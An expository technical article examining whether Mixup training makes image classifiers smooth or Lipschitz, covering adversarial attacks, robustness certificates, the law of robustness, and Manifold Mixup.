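# Does Mixup Training Produce Smooth or Lipschitz Classifiers?

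## Mixup training and the terms needed to judge it

Mixup is a way of training classifiers, most often neural networks that classify images. The network trains only on blends of two photographs, averaged in random proportions, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method as a few lines of code that improve existing networks with almost no extra computation. People have since often said that Mixup makes a classifier smooth, or that it bounds how fast the output can change when the input changes (a Lipschitz bound), and that the classifier therefore resists deliberate attempts to fool it. Judging those claims requires defining some terms and looking closely at the training rule.

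### Classifiers and standard training

A classifier is a function that takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a probability for each of $C$ classes. Its decision is the class with the highest probability. A label can also be written as a list of $C$ probabilities. A one-hot label has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for the others, so if the classes are (cat, dog), a cat has the label (1, 0).

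Inside a neural network the last layer produces raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$, known as logits. The softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Cross-entropy then measures how badly the probabilities $p$ fit the label $y$:

$$\ell(p, y) = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k$$

With a one-hot label, the cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the true class. For a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.01 if the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.99, and about 2.3 if it assigns 0.1.

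Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average loss on the original training examples. This average stands in for the average loss over every input the classifier might meet, which can't be computed because the distribution of those inputs is unknown. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) gives the usual justification, which is that minimising either average leads to the same result as the number of examples grows without limit. With a finite training set, the results can differ. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) points out that the cross-entropy loss reaches zero exactly when the prediction equals the label at every training example. This condition does not constrain the function between those examples.

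### The Mixup rule and its loss

Mixup puts training targets in that empty space. Draw two training examples $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ at random, draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and train on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)x', \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)y'.$$

Suppose $x$ is a photograph of a cat, $x'$ a photograph of a dog, and $\lambda = 0.7$. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat picture and 100 in the dog picture becomes 170, and the whole image looks like a double exposure. The target is (0.7, 0.3). If the network predicts (0.6, 0.4), the loss is

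$$-0.7\log 0.6 - 0.3\log 0.4 \approx 0.632.$$

A prediction of exactly (0.7, 0.3) would have given a loss of 0.611, the lowest possible for this target. A confident "cat" prediction of (0.99, 0.01) gives a loss of 1.389, although the same prediction on the unmixed cat photograph would give only 0.01.

The Mixup loss averages this quantity over all pairs of the $n$ training examples and all mixing weights:

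$$L_{\text{mix}}(f) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}_\lambda\,\ell\big(f(\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j),\ \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j\big)$$

This loss has a lower bound above zero because even the best prediction for a mixed label has some loss. When every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely, the loss on a pair from two different classes is at least 0.5 on average. With ten equally common classes, nine pairs in ten have different classes, so the lower bound is 0.45. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* notes that a sufficiently flexible network is near a true optimum only when its Mixup loss is near this bound.

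*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) writes a slightly more general version of the loss as a sum over pairs of classes, including each class paired with itself. For a pair of cats, the target stays at (1, 0) along the whole line between them, while for a cat and a dog it moves at a constant rate from one label to the other.

The distribution of $\lambda$ determines how far the blends lie from the original photographs. Zhang and colleagues draw $\lambda$ from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution, whose density is proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. The distribution is symmetric about one half, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of mixing. Three of the $\alpha$ values they used give very different training sets. The version of ImageNet used here has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small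 training images in 10 classes.

| $\alpha$ | Standard deviation of $\lambda$ | Typical blends | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | In about two draws out of three, one image has over 90% of the weight | ImageNet |
| 1 | 0.29 | All proportions equally likely | CIFAR-10 |
| 32 | 0.06 | About 95% of draws lie between 0.38 and 0.62 | CIFAR-10 with some labels replaced at random |

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $\lambda$ is almost always close to 0 or 1, and Mixup approaches standard training. As $\alpha$ grows, $\lambda$ concentrates near 1/2, and the network trains almost entirely on equal blends of two examples. "Trained with Mixup" therefore covers a wide range of procedures, and a finding at $\alpha = 0.2$ need not hold at $\alpha = 1$.

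In practice nobody enumerates the pairs. Networks train on small batches of examples, and it is enough to mix each batch with a shuffled copy of itself:

```python
lam   = numpy.random.beta(alpha, alpha)   # one mixing weight per batch
perm  = torch.randperm(len(x))            # shuffle the batch
x_mix = lam * x + (1 - lam) * x[perm]
y_mix = lam * y + (1 - lam) * y[perm]     # y holds one-hot labels
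loss  = cross_entropy(net(x_mix), y_mix)
```

Zhang and colleagues' published code draws its two batches from separate data loaders. They report that mixing a single batch with a shuffled copy of itself works equally well and halves the amount of data read. Each pass through the data pairs the examples differently and draws new mixing weights, so the network rarely trains on the same blend twice.

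### Why its inventors proposed it

The complaint against standard training was that it monitors the classifier at only $n$ points. A network with about as many parameters as examples can drive the loss down by memorising them, and its predictions may then change drastically just outside the training data. The remedy Zhang and colleagues adopted was already seventeen years old. In 2000 Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, observed that standard training treats the data distribution as a set of infinitely thin spikes, one at each example. They proposed replacing each spike with a small cloud of probability $P_{x_i}$ around the example, its vicinity, and minimising

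$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell(f(x), y_i)\,dP_{x_i}(x).$$

The obvious cloud is a Gaussian, which amounts to adding random noise to each input and leaving its label alone. One of their special cases bears directly on slopes. Take a linear function $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ with squared error, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. Averaging over the noise gives

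$$\mathbb{E}\,(w\cdot(x_i+\varepsilon)+b-y_i)^2 = (w\cdot x_i+b-y_i)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the squared slope, a method statisticians know as ridge regression. For non-linear functions the extra term combines successive derivatives of $f$. So there are cases in which blurring the data provably penalises steepness, and this makes the stronger claims about Mixup tempting.

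Mixup uses a different vicinity. Each example's vicinity extends along straight lines to every other training example, and the label changes along the way. Zhang and colleagues saw both features as improvements over ordinary data augmentation, such as rotating or flipping an image. Ordinary augmentation requires someone to know which changes are harmless, and it assumes that everything in the vicinity keeps the same class.

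*mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization* argues only briefly for the straight line. It says that Mixup regularises the network "to favor simple linear behavior in-between training examples", and argues that linear behaviour reduces undesirable oscillations in the predictions. It also appeals to Occam's razor, since a straight line is one of the simplest ways to get from one label to another. The paper presents these as reasons for preferring linear behaviour, not as a theorem. It mentions the Lipschitz constant when discussing rival defences, some of which control it by penalising the network's slopes directly, which takes considerable computation. Its claim for Mixup is weaker: that it penalises the gradient of the loss "along the most plausible directions", such as those towards other training points. The paper supports this claim with measurements of gradients between training examples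 on two CIFAR-10 networks.

*Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) illustrates this preference with a small calculation. Inputs take only the values $-1$ and $1$, and labels are positive a quarter of the time at $-1$ and three quarters of the time at $1$. The model is a logistic curve, $p(x) = 1/(1+e^{-(b+wx)})$. Standard training matches both frequencies exactly, with $b = 0$ and $w = \log 3$. Mixup with $\alpha = 1$ also trains on points between the two inputs, where the average targets lie on the straight line from $1/4$ to $3/4$. The logistic curve bends away from that line. At $x = 0.5$, for example, the curve gives 0.634 and the line gives 0.625. The gradient of the Mixup loss with respect to $w$ is positive at the standard solution, so the Mixup optimum has a smaller $w$. Mixup therefore flattens the classifier a little in this example, but the classifier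 no longer matches the label frequencies at the two original inputs. The example has only one input dimension, so the line between the two inputs covers every point between them, which is not the case for images with thousands of dimensions.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

From the start, part of the case for Mixup was that it makes classifiers more resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed by a small, deliberately chosen amount so that the classifier errs. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a precise definition. Given a distance and a budget $\epsilon$, an adversarial example for a correctly classified input $x$ is any valid input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ that the classifier assigns to a different class. For images, the distance is often the largest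 change to any single pixel value, so an attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly. A linear score $w\cdot x$ over $n$ pixel values, with weights of average magnitude $m$, shifts by $\epsilon m n$ if an attacker changes every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The total shift therefore grows with $n$ even when $\epsilon$ stays fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so with $m = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$ the score moves by about 1. This linearity concerns small steps in any direction from an input, whereas Mixup promotes linearity along the lines that join training examples, so the paper's explanation doesn't contradict the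 case for Mixup. However, a linear function can still be steep, so linearity alone does not make a classifier robust.

The same reasoning gave them a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f(x), y)\big)$$

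For a linear classifier with two classes, this is the worst possible perturbation. For a curved function it is only an approximation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the best attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient after each one and moving the image back within the budget whenever it leaves it.

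Defenders can turn the attack into a training method. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out, minimises the loss at the worst point near each training example:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and PGD approximates the inner maximum. Adversarial training minimizes the worst-case loss in any direction within a short distance of the data, whereas Mixup minimizes an average loss along lines between pairs of training points, which may be far apart.

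Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and for which an attack finds no adversarial example, so an attack that misses adversarial examples can overstate it. Gradient masking occurs when a classifier appears robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that exist. Croce and Hein show that this can happen when a network gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero on a computer, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change the network's decisions, but it made the attack work again on one CIFAR-10 model with this problem.

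A telltale sign is a network that withstands attacks computed from its own gradients (white-box attacks) better than attacks made without access to them (black-box attacks). The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports this pattern for networks adversarially trained with FGSM.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make robustness testing more reliable. It runs four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, is a different gradient-based attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network's outputs, up to 5,000 times per image. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. This doesn't prove that the network is robust on that input, because another attack might succeed.

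### Calibration, and the question about slopes

Mixup's blended labels also affect how confident a network becomes, which is a separate matter from whether it resists attack. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right: among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues (2015). As *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) writes it, one sorts $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ equally wide bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and computes

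$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in a bin and conf is the average confidence there. If 60 of 100 predictions have average confidence 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, and the other 40 have average confidence 0.65 and are right 70% of the time, the error is $0.6\times0.10+0.4\times0.05 = 0.08$. Overconfidence and underconfidence count alike. A low value doesn't make a classifier good, either: one that gave every image a confidence of 0.1 and was right a tenth of the time would score a perfect zero.

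None of these measures bounds how fast a network's output can change. A network can be accurate and well calibrated on ordinary photographs and still change its output abruptly a short distance away from them. Mixup places its targets on the line segments that join training examples, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 give about 1.25 billion such segments. But each segment is a line in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and an attacker can move off it in any direction. The question is whether training on these segments limits how fast the output can change throughout that space.

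## What a smooth or Lipschitz classifier is

The word "smooth" covers several properties in the literature on Mixup and robustness. Optimisation theorists usually call a function smooth when its gradient changes slowly. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) uses the word for a function whose output changes slowly. Mixup was meant to produce predictions that change linearly between training examples, and people who test defences care whether a small change to an image can alter the decision. A function can have some of these properties without having the others.

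### Four properties

A function $f$ is Lipschitz if some number $L$ satisfies

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\quad\text{for all inputs } x, x'.$$

The smallest such $L$ is the function's Lipschitz constant. For a function of one variable, this is the steepest slope between any two points on its graph.

A function is gradient-Lipschitz if its gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that $\lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x')\rVert\le\beta\lVert x-x'\rVert$ for all $x$ and $x'$. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient can change, but not how large it can be. For example, $x^2$ has slope $2x$, so $\beta = 2$, but the slope grows without limit as $x$ grows.

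A function is linear along the segment from $x$ to $x'$ if its linearity gap,

$$f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x')-\big[\lambda f(x)+(1-\lambda)f(x')\big],$$

is zero for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

The distance to the decision boundary at $x$ is the length of the smallest change to $x$ that alters the predicted class. It depends only on the classifier's predicted classes, not on the scores used to choose them.

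| Function | Lipschitz constant | Gradient-Lipschitz constant | Linear along which segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 1 | None, because the slope jumps from $-1$ to 1 at 0 | Those that do not cross 0 |
| $1000x$ | 1000 | 0 | All |
| $\sin x$ | 1 | 1 | None (from 0 to $\pi$, both ends are 0 and the middle is 1) |
| $x^2$ | None | 2 | None |
| Step from 0 to 1 at $x = 1/2$ | None | None | Those that do not cross 1/2 |

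A classifier's slope doesn't determine how far points are from its decision boundary. Suppose two training points, 0 and 1, belong to different classes. The step function puts each of them 1/2 away from the boundary, and no classifier that gets both right can put both farther away. Yet the step's slope at the jump is infinite, as *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out for the same rule in any number of dimensions. The score $0.001x$ has a tiny slope, but if the decision depends on its sign, an input at $x = 0.01$ is only 0.01 from the boundary.

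Mixup encourages linearity along the segments between training examples, but this need not limit the slope in other directions. Suppose the training examples are $(0,0)$ with label 0 and $(1,0)$ with label 1, and let $f(u,v)=u+1000v$. On the segment between them, $v=0$, so $f$ equals $u$ and matches the Mixup target at every blend. But a step of 0.001 in the $v$ direction changes the output by 1.

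### What a reported Lipschitz constant refers to

A global Lipschitz constant applies to every pair of possible inputs, including images of pure static that the classifier will never receive in practice, while a local constant applies only near a given input. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) defines $f$ as locally Lipschitz at radius $r$ around $x$ if, for every $x'$ within $r$ of $x$, each output changes by at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. A network can have a large global constant but small local constants around ordinary photographs.

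Computing the exact global Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so people report bounds or estimates. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound that is easy to compute. On a network trained without any control of its slope, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, got an upper bound about 40 times the steepest gradient they could find. Yang and colleagues instead estimate local constants by searching around each test image for the direction of fastest change and averaging the results. The search can miss the steepest direction, so this estimate tends to be too low and isn't comparable to an upper bound.

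It also matters whether the constant describes logits or probabilities. The softmax shrinks Euclidean distances at least by half, so if the logits have constant $L$, the probabilities have constant at most $L/2$. But a small constant for the probabilities does not imply a small one for the logits. For example, the score $1000x$ has slope 1000 everywhere. The logistic curve turns it into the probability $1/(1+e^{-1000x})$, which has slope 250 at $x=0$ but practically zero slope at $x=0.1$, where the curve has levelled off near 1. Anyone measuring only probabilities around confidently classified images could therefore miss that the logits are steep.

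The last choice is the norm used to measure input changes. The $\ell_2$ norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is its largest entry in absolute value. A linear score with 150,000 weights of magnitude 0.001 has a Lipschitz constant of about 0.39 under the $\ell_2$ norm and 150 under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by $8/255$, a common limit for adversarial attacks, produces a change with $\ell_2$ length 1.74. A guarantee against every $\ell_2$ change up to some length therefore covers $\ell_\infty$ changes on CIFAR-10 only up to about 1/55 of that length.

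### From slope to distance

A Lipschitz constant does yield a guarantee about decisions once the margin is known. Let the logit map $z$ have $\ell_2$ constant $L$, let $y$ be the correct class and suppose the classifier predicts it with margin

$$m=z_y(x)-\max_{k\ne y}z_k(x).$$

An attacker adds $\delta$ to the input, and the logits move by $\Delta=z(x+\delta)-z(x)$, whose length is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The lead of class $y$ over a rival $k$ changes by $\Delta_y-\Delta_k$. This is the inner product of $\Delta$ with a vector that has one entry of 1, one of $-1$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead can shrink by at most $\sqrt2\,\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$:

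$$z_y(x+\delta)-z_k(x+\delta)\ \ge\ m-\sqrt2\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2.$$

The right-hand side stays positive as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

so no smaller change can alter the decision. This is the certificate of Tsuzuku and colleagues. With $m=4$ and $L=2$ it rules out every adversarial example within an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.41. Converted to $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, that covers changes of up to about $6.5/255$ per value, which falls short of the usual $8/255$.

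A large $m/L$ proves that the boundary is far from $x$, but a small $m/L$ doesn't prove that it is near, because the function may be steepest far from $x$ or in a direction that doesn't lead towards the boundary. Replacing the global constant with a local one tightens the certificate, provided the local constant holds over the whole neighbourhood being certified.

Dividing all the logits by 100 shrinks both $L$ and the margin by a factor of 100. The largest logit is still the largest, so every decision stays the same, and so does every adversarial example. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) use this to show that for any network with a finite Lipschitz constant, there is another with constant 1 that makes the same decisions. They also trained a network whose design caps the constant at 1 to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. A classifier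 can therefore have a small Lipschitz constant for its logits and an arbitrarily complicated decision boundary. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the Lipschitz constant of a classifier's score function is uninformative on its own. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio $m/L$, which is the quantity in the certificate.

Rescaling the logits does change the stated confidence. Logits of $(10, 0)$ give the leading class a probability of 0.99995, and logits of $(0.1, 0)$ give it 0.525. Dividing logits by a constant, the temperature, is a standard way to correct an overconfident network after training, and *LiST* (2026) treats choosing a temperature and choosing a Lipschitz constant as two versions of the same problem. With Mixup, a smaller logit slope can be misleading. Blended labels discourage extreme confidence, so the slope and the margin may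 shrink by the same factor and leave the decision boundary where it was.

### The Lipschitz ideal

Requiring the outputs to equal the labels at the training points fixes the scale, and then "the smallest possible Lipschitz constant" has a definite meaning. A classifier that fits the training labels with that constant is the Lipschitz ideal. The data set a floor. Two training points at distance $\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$ with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$ force a slope of at least $\lvert y_i-y_j\rvert/\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$ between them, so

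$$L\ \ge\ L^*=\max_{i\ne j}\frac{\lvert y_i-y_j\rvert}{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert}.$$

For scalar labels a function that reaches this floor always exists, and the McShane–Whitney extension theorem gives two formulas for it:

$$F^{+}(x)=\min_i\big(y_i+L^*\lVert x-x_i\rVert\big),\qquad F^{-}(x)=\max_i\big(y_i-L^*\lVert x-x_i\rVert\big).$$

$F^+$ is the pointwise minimum of upward-opening cones with slope $L^*$, one at each labelled point. Each cone has Lipschitz constant $L^*$, so their minimum can't be steeper than that. At a training point $x_j$, the cone centred there has height $y_j$, and no other cone is lower because $y_i+L^*\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\ge y_j$ by the definition of $L^*$. So $F^+$ fits every label. The same argument works for $F^-$, with downward-opening cones and a maximum instead of a minimum.

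Every function that fits the labels with Lipschitz constant $L^*$ lies between $F^-$ and $F^+$. *Robust Pair--Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global--Local Transfer* (2026) uses the gap $F^+(x)-F^-(x)$ to measure how strongly the data constrain the function's value at a new point $x$.

For the points 0, 1 and 2 with labels 1, 0 and 1, $L^*=1$, because neighbouring points differ by 1 in both label and position and the outer two share a label. Between 0 and 2, both formulas give $\lvert x-1\rvert$, so the Lipschitz ideal there is a V. Its kink at $x=1$ means it is not gradient-Lipschitz. Outside the data, the formulas differ. At $x=3$ the lower one gives 0 and the upper one gives 2, so even if the output is limited to the range from 0 to 1, any value in that range is possible. The Mixup-optimal classifier for these points is a different function, because blending the two outer points can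 produce the middle point with the target 1, although its own label is 0.

With several classes and one-hot labels, two different labels are $\sqrt2$ apart. If $D$ is the smallest Euclidean distance between training examples of different classes, the floor is $L^*=\sqrt2/D$, and Kirszbraun's theorem guarantees a function that attains it. Each training example then has margin 1, so the certificate gives it a radius of

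$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2/D}=\frac{D}{2}.$$

No classifier that fits the data can guarantee a radius larger than $D/2$ at every training point, where $D$ is the distance between the closest two training points with different labels. The decision boundary has to cross the segment between those two points, so at least one of them is within $D/2$ of the boundary.

### Whether real images allow one

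The floor $L^*$ is low only if images of different classes are far apart. Yang and colleagues measured this distance in $\ell_\infty$ on four standard image collections, with pixel values between 0 and 1. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photos of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of ImageNet's classes. A classifier can withstand a budget $\epsilon$ at every training image only if different classes are at least $2\epsilon$ apart, so the last column divides the separation by $2\epsilon$.

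| Data | Usual attack budget $\epsilon$ | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training separation divided by $2\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

In CIFAR-10, training images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart in $\ell_\infty$ distance. Each class can therefore have a score that equals 1 on its own training images and 0 on all others, with a Lipschitz constant of about 4.7 in that distance. An attack with budget $8/255$ on a training image could then change any of these scores by at most 0.15.

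Yang and colleagues had to remove a few images to get these figures. They removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, because one image appeared twice with different labels and another was mostly noise. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. A single duplicate with conflicting labels makes $L^*$ infinite, so $L^*$ is sensitive to data errors that hardly affect accuracy.

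Mixup's blends can also raise the minimum slope a function needs to fit its training targets exactly. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (Baena, Drumetz and Gripon, 2022) reports this minimum for CIFAR-10, using Euclidean distances between images and counting any two different labels as 1 apart. It was 0.073 for the original training set and rose to 0.11 after they added all the segments between images of the same class, with every point on a segment given that class's label. Trained networks may be far steeper than either minimum.

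Yang and colleagues prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists when any two classes are at least $2r$ apart. Their classifier gives each class the score $\text{dist}(x,\text{class})/r$ and chooses the class with the lowest score. At a data point, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the point by up to $r$ raises the correct class's score by at most 1 and lowers the others by at most 1, so no other class scores lower than the correct one. They conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these data.

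The formula requires the distance to every image that could belong to a class, but a finite training set contains only some of them. Measuring the distance to the training images alone gives the nearest-neighbour rule, which assigns a new image the label of the closest training image. *Metric Learning via Maximizing the Lipschitz Margin Ratio* (2018) shows that the average of $F^+$ and $F^-$ makes the same decisions as that rule. Baena and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, classifying by Euclidean pixel distance beats guessing but is far less accurate than good networks. A function can therefore be the Lipschitz ideal for the training set and still classify new images poorly.

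*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (2013) describes how von Luxburg and Bousquet reduced classification without training errors to finding a Lipschitz function that agrees with the data. If the function has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $1/L$ serves as the margin. But *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (2026) explains that the full class of Lipschitz functions is so expressive that learning is hard unless the space has a low enough dimension.

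Yang and colleagues found a gap of this kind in trained networks in 2020. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood a ten-step PGD attack on about 93% of training images and 44% of test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

### How large the network must be

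Even where a Lipschitz ideal exists, a given network may be too small to represent it. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness makes this precise. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the input dimension and $P$ the number of parameters. Suppose that the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2>0$, and that a network's mean squared training error is below $\sigma^2$ by an amount $\eta$. Then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, its $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant is at least of order

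$$\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}.$$

The theorem also assumes that no parameter is extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a modest Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at nearly all inputs. Points drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere satisfy this condition.

The proof starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ and random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. To fit the labels, the function must take both values. But isoperimetry keeps it close to its average, so it takes at least one of them with a probability of only about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance of fitting all $n$ labels is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $P$ parameters behaves roughly like a collection of $e^{P}$ functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{P-nd/L^2}$. This is negligible unless $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/P}$.

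With as many parameters as examples, the bound is of order $\sqrt d$. It drops to a constant once there are about $nd$ parameters. That many are enough for well-separated points on a sphere, where Bubeck and Sellke build a function with a bounded Lipschitz constant by placing one small bump at each training input.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" gives only a rough estimate for real data, presented as highly speculative. If MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, a robust fit would need $10^6$ to $10^7$ parameters. In experiments, robust training had begun to work at $2\times10^5$ to $3\times10^6$. The estimate for ImageNet was $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, 10 to 1,000 times the size of the robustly trained networks of 2021. The experiments used $\ell_\infty$ attacks, whereas the theorem concerns $\ell_2$.

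The law also doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, because it assumes label noise. When classes are cleanly separated and labels have no noise, the theorem doesn't rule out a small network that fits the data perfectly with a small Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke suggest interpreting $\sigma^2$ on real data as the error that good models can't remove, but this interpretation isn't part of the proof.

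Later work has relaxed the other assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, allow any distribution on a bounded space and obtain two weaker lower bounds, of order $\sqrt{n/P}$ and $n^{1/d}$. The second holds for networks of any size, because enough points in a bounded space must lie close together. It is weak for images. Ignoring constants, MNIST's 60,000 examples give a bound of 1.01 at the full 784 dimensions and about 2 at an effective dimension of 15.

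The law of robustness holds even with very large weights for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proves a bound of order $\sqrt{n/w}$ for $w$ such units, up to one logarithmic factor. With one more layer, the law requires a restriction on the weights, because Bubeck and Sellke found networks of that depth with huge weights that violate it.

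These bounds concern the slope of a score, which can be meaningless for a classifier because rescaling the score changes its slope without changing the predicted classes. von Berg and colleagues therefore prove a version for the average distance to the decision boundary. Under isoperimetry, and when the best achievable error is above zero, a classifier that fits the training data with only about $n$ parameters has a small average distance to the boundary, and a large average distance requires about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had a larger estimated distance to the boundary. The ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant also rose with width for fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Those CIFAR-10 networks reached only about 50% test accuracy, so the trend may not hold for the much more accurate networks that people train with Mixup.

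A low Lipschitz constant $L$ alone also doesn't guarantee low error on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows this for squared error. If a function fits noisy labels exactly, its worst-case training loss under input changes of length $\rho$ is at most $(L\rho)^2$, but its expected loss on new data is at least $\sigma^2$. For example, if $L\rho=0.1$ and $\sigma^2=0.05$, the function looks robust on the training set, where its worst-case loss is at most 0.01, but its expected loss on new inputs is at least five times that even without an attack.

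## The methods that interpolate training data

Later methods keep Mixup's basic structure and change its parts. Most of them minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\;\ell\big(f(h_\lambda(x,x')),\ t_\lambda\big),$$

where $h_\lambda$ combines two examples and $t_\lambda$ is the target for the combination. The methods differ in what they mix, in how they choose the pairs and the mixing weight, and in what they use as the target. Several of the papers promise smoothness, and they don't all mean the same thing by it.

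### Hidden features, patches and salient regions

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, moved the mixing inside the network. Split the network at layer $k$ into a lower part $g_k$, which turns an image into hidden features, and an upper part $f_k$, which turns those features into a prediction. For each batch, the algorithm picks $k$ at random from a chosen set of layers, runs both images through $g_k$, and trains on

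$$\ell\big(f_k(\lambda g_k(x)+(1-\lambda)g_k(x')),\ \lambda y+(1-\lambda)y'\big).$$

If the set contains only the input layer, this is ordinary Mixup. Deeper layers are included because they hold higher-level information, and averages of that information are more likely to be meaningful than averages of pixels, which look like double exposures. Training also adjusts the lower layers, so the network can learn features that suit mixing.

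Verma and colleagues prove that if the lower layers can compute any function and the hidden layer has at least $C-1$ dimensions for $C$ classes, then a linear upper part can match every mixed label exactly. In the earlier example, the points 0, 1 and 2 have labels 1, 0 and 1, and ordinary Mixup can give the middle point the wrong target. If $g_k$ sends both outer points to the feature value 1 and the middle point to 0, a blend of the outer points stays at 1 and no longer coincides with the middle point.

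This construction doesn't limit the slope of the whole network. When mixing happens in a hidden layer, the lower layers process only original images. In the example, $g_k$ could equal 1 everywhere except within 0.001 of the middle point without changing the loss. The upper part would have slope 1, while the whole network would change from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.001.

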